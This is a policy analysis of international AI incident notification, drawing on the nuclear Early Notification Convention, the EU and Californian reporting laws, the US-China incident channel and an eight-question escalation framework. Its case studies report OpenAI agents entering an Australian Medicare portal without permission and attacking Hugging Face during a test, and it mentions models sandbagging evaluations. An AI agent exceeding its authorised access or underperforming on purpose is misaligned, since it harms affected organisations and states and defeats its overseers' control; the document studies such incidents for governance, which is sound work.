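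Forty-one parties regretted, in the *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (EEAS, 2023), that the summary did not accurately reflect discussions of the invasion and the plant's seizure. They said these discussions had taken place in every country group. The convention's parties had discussed the largest safety problem in Europe but could not agree to describe it plainly to the public.

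Before the 2026 meeting, Russia went further and claimed in its national report that the plant had passed to its jurisdiction. European regulators had expected trouble. The *ENSREG-WENRA Statement on Ukraine 2026*, issued that March, lists repeated losses of outside power at Ukrainian nuclear sites and commits the regulators to working with their governments on a common position.

Euratom and every EU member except Hungary condemned Russia's claim in a written statement to the IAEA meeting, and eleven other countries aligned themselves with the statement. It listed ten articles of the Convention that Russia was preventing Ukraine from fulfilling, including those on inspection and emergency planning. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argued that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant and asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting.

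The summary report contains no such rejection. It does record the loss of control, which the 2023 report did not, and it mentions the plant by its initials in a footnote. Euratom and its allies welcomed this progress, which was modest for three years of diplomacy.

The quarrel did not stop the rest of the review. Ukraine filed a national report and put 276 questions to other parties, about 5% of the total. But the review no longer works for Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine has the right to report on the plant but cannot inspect it, and most of the governments that spoke up do not accept reports from Russia, which can. Foreign governments learn more from the IAEA experts stationed at the site under arrangements separate from the review.

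The IAEA's General Conference, which can decide by vote, has been blunter. In September 2026, 63 countries supported a resolution calling for Russian personnel to leave and for Ukraine to regain full control, as the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET reported in *63 countries supported IAEA resolution calling for withdrawal of Russian personnel* (2026). The plant remained under Russian control and had recently gone almost three weeks without outside power. Voting let governments state the problem openly but gave them no means of removing the Russian army.

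### What does good compliance prove?

Scholars of international law have disagreed since the 1990s about how to interpret a record like this. In *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out what became known as the managerial view. They argued that governments usually mean to keep the treaties they sign, and that when they fail, it is usually because the wording is unclear, they lack money or expertise, or change takes time. In their view, punishment does little to solve these problems, and governments are rarely willing to impose it. They recommended reporting, technical help and persistent questioning, much the same approach that the Convention on Nuclear Safety takes.

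In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that governments tend to choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They did not dispute that governments mostly comply, but argued that high compliance may show only that a treaty is shallow. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves governments from what they would otherwise have done. Governments can gain more by breaking a deeper treaty, so deeper treaties need more enforcement.

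The participation figures support Chayes and Chayes's managerial view. Every party with a nuclear power plant filed a report in 2026 without threat of punishment, and most of those that failed to file are poor countries with small administrations and no reactors. The parties responded by offering training, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. China's late report fits their view less well, but lateness is a minor failing.

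Filing a report, however, takes some of officials' time and perhaps embarrasses them, whereas raising a sea wall or closing a reactor is far more expensive. Japan could comply with the reporting rules for years while its regulator remained close to the industry. When Switzerland proposed a duty that would have required some owners to rebuild parts of old plants, the parties turned it into a non-binding declaration. Deeper commitments did appear in the European Union, which has a court, and at American plants, where the regulator could order a shutdown and a bad grade raised insurance premiums. This pattern fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement.

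The argument that successful treaties are shallow, requiring little that governments would not have done anyway, is hard to disprove. Nobody can observe what a government would have done without a treaty, so a critic can make this claim about almost any treaty that succeeds. Some useful cooperation needs no enforcement. The IAEA team that visited Switzerland in 2021 had no power to impose anything, and the Swiss invited it knowing that it would probably criticise them.

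On balance, the record on safety fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument better. The Convention has made governments report regularly and has given regulators a place to compare problems. It has helped some regulators, such as the Swiss, put a known weakness on their government's agenda. There is no good evidence that the Convention has made a government carry out an expensive safety improvement that the government was determined to avoid.

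## Who must now tell other states about an AI incident?

No treaty appears to oblige a government to warn others promptly about an AI incident. At the end of 2026, it is companies that must report certain incidents, to regulators in the European Union and California. New York's duty starts on 1 January 2027. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other, but they have published no rules for using it.

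The nearest thing to a treaty duty to tell other states about an AI incident is in the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The Council, an organisation of 46 European states, opened the convention for signature in 2024. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States that join must exchange relevant information, where appropriate, about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the convention sets no deadline and does not list the events that require a warning, so a government could stay silent for months after an incident without clearly breaking it.

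Older international law might help a state harmed by an AI incident. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The harmed state could argue that a government that knows an AI system is about to damage another country has a similar duty to warn it. No court appears to have applied the case to AI, and a ruling would come years after the state needed the warning.

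### What companies must tell regulators

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | The European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay |
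| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | The same | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with the most computing power | The state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents", such as a death caused by loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
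| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours |

Article 55 of the AI Act covers the models most likely to lead to AGI, while a separate article covers reporting for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that refuse to sign it must still report under the Act. The code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act, and it sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signatories agree to report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten.

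These rules are stricter than the Early Notification Convention in some ways. Three of the four set fixed deadlines, while the convention only requires a party to notify "forthwith". Regulators can also penalize developers that fail to report. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, and New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million.

The deadlines are still too long for some emergencies. California's 24-hour rule covers only imminent danger to people. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) might spread through foreign computer networks without threatening anyone's life. Even if California counted this as a critical safety incident, the developer would have fifteen days to report it.

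None of the four rules requires anyone to notify a foreign government. California's emergency office and attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security. The permitted recipients do not include foreign governments. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual summary, but it will be anonymous and will come too late to serve as a warning. New York's law does not require anyone to notify foreign governments either.

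Information can travel further under the EU's rules. The AI Office serves 27 countries, so one company's report can reach several governments. The AI Act also permits, but does not require, the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have confidentiality arrangements.

The AI Act also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. An American developer may therefore have to report an incident to the EU even though no federal AI law requires it to tell the US government. This is the closest existing law comes to requiring disclosure abroad, and it works because the company wants to sell in Europe. A government that kept its AGI project secret would not have that incentive, because it would have no product to sell there.

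The lack of a federal system for reporting AI incidents in the United States also matters for diplomacy. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the US government broadcaster VOA that the United States and China would each need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two countries could agree on a threshold for telling each other. The Early Notification Convention likewise leaves reporting by plant operators to national law.

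### The US-China incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

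The White House announced the channel on 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit. Its fact sheet formally named the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange by November. It said the two countries had also agreed on a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but did not define an incident.

Beijing published its own account the next day. The release, carried in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), also mentioned a dialogue on risks and benefits, a round in November and a channel for incidents. The main difference was the name of the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese release kept "artificial intelligence". The wording could matter in practice if either government later claimed that a system was not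 advanced enough for the channel to cover.

President Donald Trump had played down expectations before the summit. He wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Agreeing to talk about incidents was compatible with this position because it didn't require either government to regulate anything.

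ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech in New York on 10 November, described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss keeping humans in command. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

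EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not list those topics. According to the same article, neither government had said by 17 November who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. They may have settled some of this in private, but what they had made public was much thinner than the nuclear treaty:

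| | Early Notification Convention | US-China channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Five conditions in Article 1 | "Serious incidents", not defined |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | None, though Bessent spoke of swift notice |
| Contents of a warning | A list in Article 5 | Not published |
| Contact point | Each party must name one that is always available | Not published |
| Who is warned | The IAEA, affected states and then all parties | The other government |
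| Legal form | A binding treaty | A commitment announced by the two leaders |

The missing contact point would be the easiest to set up. Japan's regulator and the IAEA were in touch within hours of the 2011 earthquake partly because each already knew whom to call. Triolo suggested that existing AI safety institutions or new regulators could provide technical staff for the channel. The two governments could arrange that without first agreeing on a complete definition of an incident.

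Without a shared threshold, though, one government might not call the other, or its call might cause confusion. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, that the two countries lack common criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A government could then mistake a technical failure for an attack. Officials could use the announced channel to correct such a mistake, if they used it in time and the other side believed them.

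### Did the November round take place?

The Los Angeles Times reported on 17 November 2026 (*A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*) that Bessent would meet He in Shenzhen that week to discuss the emergency channel, safety protocols and standards for testing models. It added that their earlier talks had produced few tangible results.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries. China's account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

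Bessent described the most specific result of the talks. He told the television network CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. The understanding also does not require governments to notify other states of AI incidents, so a government could keep humans in charge of its weapons and still hide a laboratory accident.

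United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed a separate session of the AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade consultation mechanism, so the leaders' meeting was probably not the promised round. It is unclear whether the November session took place.

Running the dialogue through trade talks puts it in the hands of Bessent and He, who are senior, meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. But it also exposes the channel to trade disputes. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. If either government suspended the trade talks in protest, the channel could lose the officials who are meant to set it up. The IAEA's incident centre does not depend on any two governments being on good terms.

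Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship allows. He expects China to keep competing because it is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Even so, he sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks. Triolo is somewhat more hopeful and thinks a channel could stay useful when tensions rise, depending on how well it protects sensitive information.

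The channel gives other countries no rights, even though an AI agent can damage their computers just as easily. Australia has said that an agent built by the American company OpenAI breached a government health data portal, but the arrangement would not oblige the United States to tell Australia about such a case. Sweden was in much the same position before Chernobyl, with no right to be told about a Soviet nuclear accident. Still, two governments can act faster than a hundred, and these two matter most because their companies lead the field.

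### Three proposals for a wider duty

In September 2026, an article in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* used the alarms at Forsmark to argue for an international system of AI notification. According to a summary by the Iranian agency Mehr News, governments, large AI companies and large providers of computing power could have a duty to act when an incident has effects across a border. They would have to name someone responsible for handling it and give those affected the technical information they need. The article draws on arrangements for aviation safety and cybercrime as well as the nuclear treaty.

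Its main example is an AI agent running in data centres in the Gulf that attacks a French company. The company can see that something powerful has broken in through a third party's computers, but not who is behind it. The French government has little time to decide whether it faces a crime, a test that has gone wrong or a foreign intelligence operation. If it guesses wrongly, it might respond with sanctions or a cyberattack of its own.

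The example is a good reason to include companies. If the state where the system runs had the duty to warn, as Moser has it for nuclear plants, the duty would fall on the Gulf state, whose officials might know nothing about the model or its users. The developer or the data centre's owner would be much more likely to have the facts.

Treaties normally bind states, so each state would have to impose the duty to notify on its companies by law. The European Union and California already have laws that a government could extend to require notice to other countries. A country that hosted large data centres but passed no such law would leave a gap, much as a nuclear state outside the Early Notification Convention does. Companies would also need some protection, since admitting to a foreign government that their model had caused damage there could lead to a lawsuit or prosecution.

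In an open letter on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a more ambitious arrangement in which an international body would oversee AI systems capable of serious cyberattacks. The body would set standards for containing such systems and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the scientists eventually want made public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), based on a Reuters story.

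The letter asks organisations that develop or test these systems to adopt strict containment standards immediately, without waiting for governments to create the body. It also asks them to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first and to accept independent oversight. If "organisations" includes government laboratories, the proposal would apply to a state AGI project as well as to companies, but a government would still have to agree to let the overseers in.

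A registry lets developers learn from one another's failures and lets researchers see which failures recur, so a report is still useful a month after the incident. But a government trying to stop an ongoing attack needs an immediate warning by telephone. The scientists' proposal is also harder for states to accept than either nuclear treaty, because it includes common technical standards, which they kept out of the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

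Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote their 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Most of the report's contributors came from Chinese companies and research institutes, and some came from universities and organisations abroad. The report lists both nuclear treaties among the precedents for governing AI, and uses nuclear safety to show that governance can be "both coercive and cooperative".

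This lesson does not fit the Early Notification Convention and the Convention on Nuclear Safety well. Neither has inspectors, so an AI version of them would not be coercive. The coercive part of the nuclear system comes from a third treaty on the same list, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material.

The report cites a public health agreement, the International Health Regulations, as a model for sharing information about AI risks quickly. Under the regulations, states report disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization. Outbreaks are arguably closer to AI incidents than reactor accidents are, because a disease can spread from country to country and be hard to trace.

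For AI, Zeng and colleagues propose a monitoring network within a multilateral framework such as the United Nations. Through it, governments, companies and others would disclose information about advanced models and safety incidents. They also want joint emergency measures that could suspend dangerous research, restrict funding or stop a system from going into use. The power to halt another country's research would go far beyond anything in the nuclear safety treaties. Their disclosure proposal is much softer, since they write of "facilitating" disclosure among "stakeholders" and do not say who would have to report what, or by when.

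### Washington's objection to "global governance"

The Trump administration accepts talks with China but rejects international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. The administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

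Trump has taken the same position. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. In Shenzhen he also described AI as "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said that "we have to watch it".

These statements probably rule out American support, while Trump is president, for both the scientists' body and the United Nations system that Zeng and colleagues want. European support is uncertain too. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the scientists published their letter that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act regulates companies, but it gives European governments no right to be told about AI incidents by the United States or China.

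The objection applies less clearly to a duty to warn. The Early Notification Convention does not regulate how a state designs or runs its reactors, and the United States signed it under Reagan. The present administration has taken a more limited step by agreeing to exchange alerts with China. It would have to go further to accept a binding duty to warn many countries, especially if an international office relayed the warnings, because Kratsios objects to what such arrangements might lead to as well as what they initially require.

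## Which AI incidents should trigger a duty to notify?

The United States and China have not published a trigger for their incident channel, and any treaty on AI warnings would need one. The Early Notification Convention is a reasonable place to start because its five conditions are short and governments have left them unchanged since 1986. Some need only small changes to fit AI, but others rely on properties of radioactive material that software lacks.

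### The five conditions, rewritten for AI

| Condition in 1986 | Possible version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An accident has happened | An event has happened, whether accidental or deliberate | Some harm builds up without any single event |
| It involves a listed facility or activity under the party's jurisdiction or control | It involves an AI system above a set level of computing power or capability, under the party's jurisdiction or control | Weaker systems can also do harm |
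| Radioactive material is escaping or likely to escape | A model has been stolen, an agent has broken out of its authorised limits, or a model has given expert help with a weapon, or one of these is likely | The developer may not notice |
| The material has crossed a border or may cross one | People or computers in another state are affected or may be | Almost any online system can reach another country |
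| It could matter for radiological safety in another state | It could matter for safety or security in another state | There is no common unit of harm |

The word "accident" is the easiest to replace. A thief who copies a model creates the same danger as an employee who publishes it by mistake. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, considered using intent as a test but rejected it. They reasoned that responders can rarely establish intent early and don't need it to decide whether to involve other countries.

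The list of facilities is harder to adapt to AI. The drafters of 1986 could list reactors and fuel plants because these are large, few and easy to recognise. An AI treaty could instead use a computing threshold, as California's SB 53 does. That law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, so everyone would know in advance which projects the duty covered. But better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing, and Gomez and colleagues point out that models below California's threshold can still contribute to serious harm.

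A capability threshold would match the danger more closely. It might cover any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. But somebody has to test for the capability, and researchers have found that models sometimes deliberately underperform in tests. A third option is to name the projects in the treaty. That would leave little room for dispute about which projects are covered, but it would include only those that governments had admitted to, and a new laboratory could overtake them within a year or two. The best choice is probably a computing threshold, with a capability test to bring in dangerous models that fall below it.

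The theft of a model's weights is the closest counterpart to a release of radioactive material. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Stolen weights are worse than fallout in one respect, because they do not decay or thin out with distance. Copying leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice the theft.

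Whether to require notification is less clear when an agent exceeds its authorised limits, because agents often try things that fail. A workable rule would probably count only cases in which the agent entered a system without permission. Expert help with a biological or chemical weapon differs because the model stays in place while information escapes, perhaps to one user whose location and plans the developer does not know.

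The 1986 treaty requires a warning once a release is likely. A similar rule for AI would require a state to give notice when a developer found an intruder in the network that held its model weights, before anyone had confirmed a theft. California's law, by contrast, counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

If an AI treaty copied the condition that an incident "may cross" a border, almost every serious incident would qualify. In 1986 a government could argue that a reactor 1,500 kilometres inland was too far away to affect its neighbours, but an AI agent in Nevada can reach a server in Sydney as easily as one in Reno. The condition would still help to decide whom to warn. After a break-in, that would be the state whose computers the agent had entered. Every party would need to know about a theft of model weights, because nobody could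 say where the copies would turn up.

Most of the filtering would therefore depend on the last condition, significance, which has no agreed measure. Health authorities can compare radiation doses because they use the same units, but they have no common unit for a power cut, a stolen database and a large volume of faked images. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's AI Act mostly relies on the word "serious". Gomez and colleagues find that the Californian thresholds are likely to exclude incidents just below them, and that the European wording is hard to apply under time pressure.

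### Who would notice?

Alarms at Forsmark revealed the Chernobyl accident, but an AI incident may not trigger any alarm. The human hackers behind the SolarWinds campaign planted malicious code in widely used software and kept their access for about fourteen months before anyone discovered it. Roughly 18,000 organisations received the compromised updates. AI agents could presumably stay hidden in similar ways.

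Tracing an AI incident to its source is also harder than tracing a radioactive release. Weather data narrowed the source of the 2017 ruthenium release to one region, but an AI agent can run on rented computers in a third country, as in *Foreign Policy*'s example from the Gulf. More than a third of recent incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, have no known developer, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite.

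One of the main reasons governments have had to report nuclear accidents is that others would find out anyway. That reason is weaker for AI incidents, where the developer holds most of the early evidence. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and observe that developers have the least incentive to report what they see. But developers can't see everything either. A company may know that its model explained how to make a toxin, but not whether the user made it. If a trigger requires proof of harm, the company can truthfully say that it has none. A treaty would do better to define the trigger by things a developer can observe, such as a missing access log or an agent that will not stop.

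Some harms have no single moment that would trigger a warning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harm as banks treat fraud, by agreeing on a normal level and reporting any marked rise above it. That may be good regulation, but it suits periodic reports better than urgent warnings.

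### Do nuclear comparisons mislead?

Critics of nuclear comparisons would expect these difficulties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the objections to doing so. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, and that software is harder to detect than nuclear material. They add that companies do much of the AI research, that the technology changes quickly and unpredictably, and that there is no consensus about AI's risks like the one about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima.

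Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, accepts that the differences are large but argues that the comparison is still useful. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe rivalry over AI precisely, including where it differs from the Cold War. It also offers warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead could be rejected for the same reason. Hatz adds that the early proposals for nuclear control make equally ambitious ideas about AI easier to discuss. She also thinks it is useful to find out that a nuclear rule doesn't work for AI.

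Her argument is a convincing defence of studying nuclear history, but it is less useful to someone drafting a treaty, who needs to know which clauses will work. Her review also cannot show how often the analogy misleads people, because she selected works that use nuclear cases to make recommendations about AI. Scholars who think the comparison is worthless are unlikely to write many such works.

The difficulty of detecting AI incidents from outside is a serious objection to a duty to notify. Outside evidence forced the Soviet Union to disclose the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and rewording the trigger cannot supply such evidence for AI incidents. The breadth of AI's uses and its private ownership are not serious obstacles. The Early Notification Convention already covers hospital isotopes as well as reactors, and governments still give the warning for the many nuclear plants that companies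 own.

### The eight questions of Gomez and colleagues

Gomez and colleagues, who worked with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and the policy organisation The Future Society, designed a trigger for AI from the beginning instead of adapting a nuclear one. They started with 27 possible tests, taken from AI laws and from fields such as health, finance and aviation, and kept eight. Whoever assesses an incident works through them in order:

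1. Did AI help cause the incident? If this is unclear, the case stays open while the assessors look for more evidence.
2. Does the system belong to a field that the rules exclude?
3. Has one of three especially dangerous conditions arisen? If so, escalate at once.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If so, assess the related incidents together.
5. Has harm in a recognised category reached a severe level? If so, escalate.
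6. Is the incident spreading in a way that other countries must help to contain, or has it already done harm in two or more of them? If so, escalate.
7. Has it done permanent harm with consequences in other countries? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness others may share? If so, send an alert.

Escalating means bringing in other countries for a joint response, while an alert only gives them information or support. Anything that passes through all eight questions without a result is dropped. The preprint proposes no excluded fields at the second step, although it drops a test case about military targeting as out of scope.

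Like "likely to escape" in the 1986 treaty, the third question covers cases where harm has not yet been confirmed. These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights when nobody has confirmed that they are contained, and a developer that cannot confirm it is able to correct or shut down its system. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a shorter account by Gomez and Machado, explains that these cases leave little time to intervene and that no single organisation can see the whole path from danger to harm. By the time someone confirms the harm, it may be too late to prevent more.

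To find patterns, assessors look for earlier incidents with the same root cause. They go back about 30 days if the incidents share a technical component, 60 if they involve similar uses or similar groups of people, and 90 if different models have started behaving the same way. One company can check its own components, but the other comparisons need data from several companies, and no institution now collects that data.

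The severity scale has five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Assessors apply it separately to ten categories of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and damage to democratic norms. Level 4 in any one category is enough to escalate. A separate measure, D, is the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). Assessors estimate D separately for stopping the process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and repairing the effects on society. They will seldom know the true value in the first hours, so they use the worst value that the early evidence allows and lower it later if they can.

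A near miss triggers an alert only if it could have caused level 4 or 5 harm and the same failure could plausibly affect other developers or countries. This criterion is broader than the 1986 treaty's. In one test case, security researchers got into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. They reported the problem before anyone was known to have done serious damage, and the framework produced an alert.

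Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three were dropped. The framework worked well on distinct events in which AI's role was clear, such as a campaign by state-backed hackers who used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries. It handled harm spread over many people badly. Users of xAI's Grok created sexualised images of real people without their consent, at up to 6,700 an hour, and regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations. The preprint states in one place that the combined harm crossed the severity threshold, but in another that the harm reached only level 3 and the incident was escalated because it had crossed borders. Since the scale's designers reached both results for the same incident, two governments using it are likely to disagree as well.

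### Two yes answers and a 24-hour limit

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, use a shorter test. When a disease outbreak occurs, a national office asks whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment, even if it does not know what caused the outbreak. Governments must always report smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, new types of human influenza and SARS, without applying the test.

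Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea of an automatic list for their third question, but they left out unusualness because a new kind of event is not necessarily dangerous. The health rule counts unusualness but avoids this problem by also requiring a yes to a second question. This approach could be valuable for AI, where the first case of a new behaviour may do little damage and still be the one other governments most need to hear about.

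The regulations also let WHO act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers. It can ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. The IAEA has no comparable right under the Early Notification Convention. When it asked governments about the ruthenium in 2017, it had to accept their denials. But a duty to reply does not guarantee a quick answer. WHO asked China on 1 January 2020 about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan and received information on 3 January.

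A power to request verification would suit AI incidents, because victims may see the effects without knowing the source. A victim's government could report a suspicious intrusion to an international office, which could then ask the few states with leading AI companies to check whether one of their systems was responsible. Even if a state denied responsibility, there would be a dated, written record of its denial.

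### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, gives this sequence:

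| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

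The portal held aggregated figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the government's systems failed to detect the intrusion and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. Albanese also warned that the agent might have affected three other government health websites. Officials described the agent's contact with those sites as authorised access to public information, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

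Australia waited 83 days for the email. No trigger could have helped during the first 54 days, because apparently nobody knew there was anything to report. A duty to notify could have shortened the wait by at most the 29 days after OpenAI recorded the incident, or slightly more if the company knew earlier. The duty would also have depended on an American law requiring OpenAI to tell the US government promptly.

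The agent had exceeded its limits and entered a computer in another country, so the only doubt under the translated 1986 trigger is whether the breach was significant. By August OpenAI had good reason to think that the agent had seen nothing sensitive, and an American official could have argued that the breach did not matter for Australia's safety. That argument would be weak if the treaty also covered security, because OpenAI could not know whether someone else had used the same way in, and only Australia could check. Under that broader wording, notice was due around 12 August.

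The framework of Gomez and colleagues would probably have led to an alert at most. The agent had not stolen weights or helped with a weapon, and OpenAI does not seem to have lost the ability to stop it. The harm was minor, had ended and was confined to Australia. The framework's test of whether two or more countries have suffered harm leaves a gap, because a country harmed from abroad needs a warning even if it is the only one harmed. Even an alert would have required the assessors to decide that the breach could easily have been severe, and they might not have done so, because the portal never held patient records.

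A test like the one for disease outbreaks would have given a clearer answer. The breach was unusual, since it may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. It had also crossed a border, and the same behaviour could have recurred elsewhere. The breach would therefore have met two of the test's criteria, so notice would have been due by about 13 August.

A warning in August would have let Australia close the weakness about a month sooner. There is no sign that anyone exploited it in the meantime, so the practical benefit would probably have been small. A permanent contact point like those under the Early Notification Convention would also have helped. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and the officials responsible for national cybersecurity didn't hear about it until nine days later.

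### The attack on Hugging Face

The second case was larger and came to light much faster. It was an attack on Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models and data that developers worldwide download. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test had taken part.

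The attacker and victim were both American, so a trigger requiring harm abroad would not have applied. The 1986 convention is broader because it covers effects that "may" cross a border. If the agents had altered a popular model, developers in dozens of countries could have downloaded it. Until investigators ruled this out, the American government would have had to treat it as possible. The government could have named the source from 20 July, the day OpenAI identified its agents, provided the company told it at once.

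Under Gomez and colleagues' framework, the result depends on how assessors read the condition about control. OpenAI could presumably have shut the agents down at any time, but for a week after the attack it did not know that it needed to. If a developer must know what its agents are doing to have a "confirmed ability to intervene", the case called for immediate escalation. If being able to shut them down is enough, assessors would next have considered the possible spread through downloads and might have sent only an alert.

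The health rule is useful here because it applies before the cause is known. American officials who read Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July and suspected an AI agent could have answered yes to at least two questions that day, which would have made notice due on 17 July. Other governments could already read the disclosure, so an early notice would have added little except a contact for questions. A second message on 20 July would have been more useful, because it would have told those governments that the attack came from a company's test and not a foreign intelligence service.

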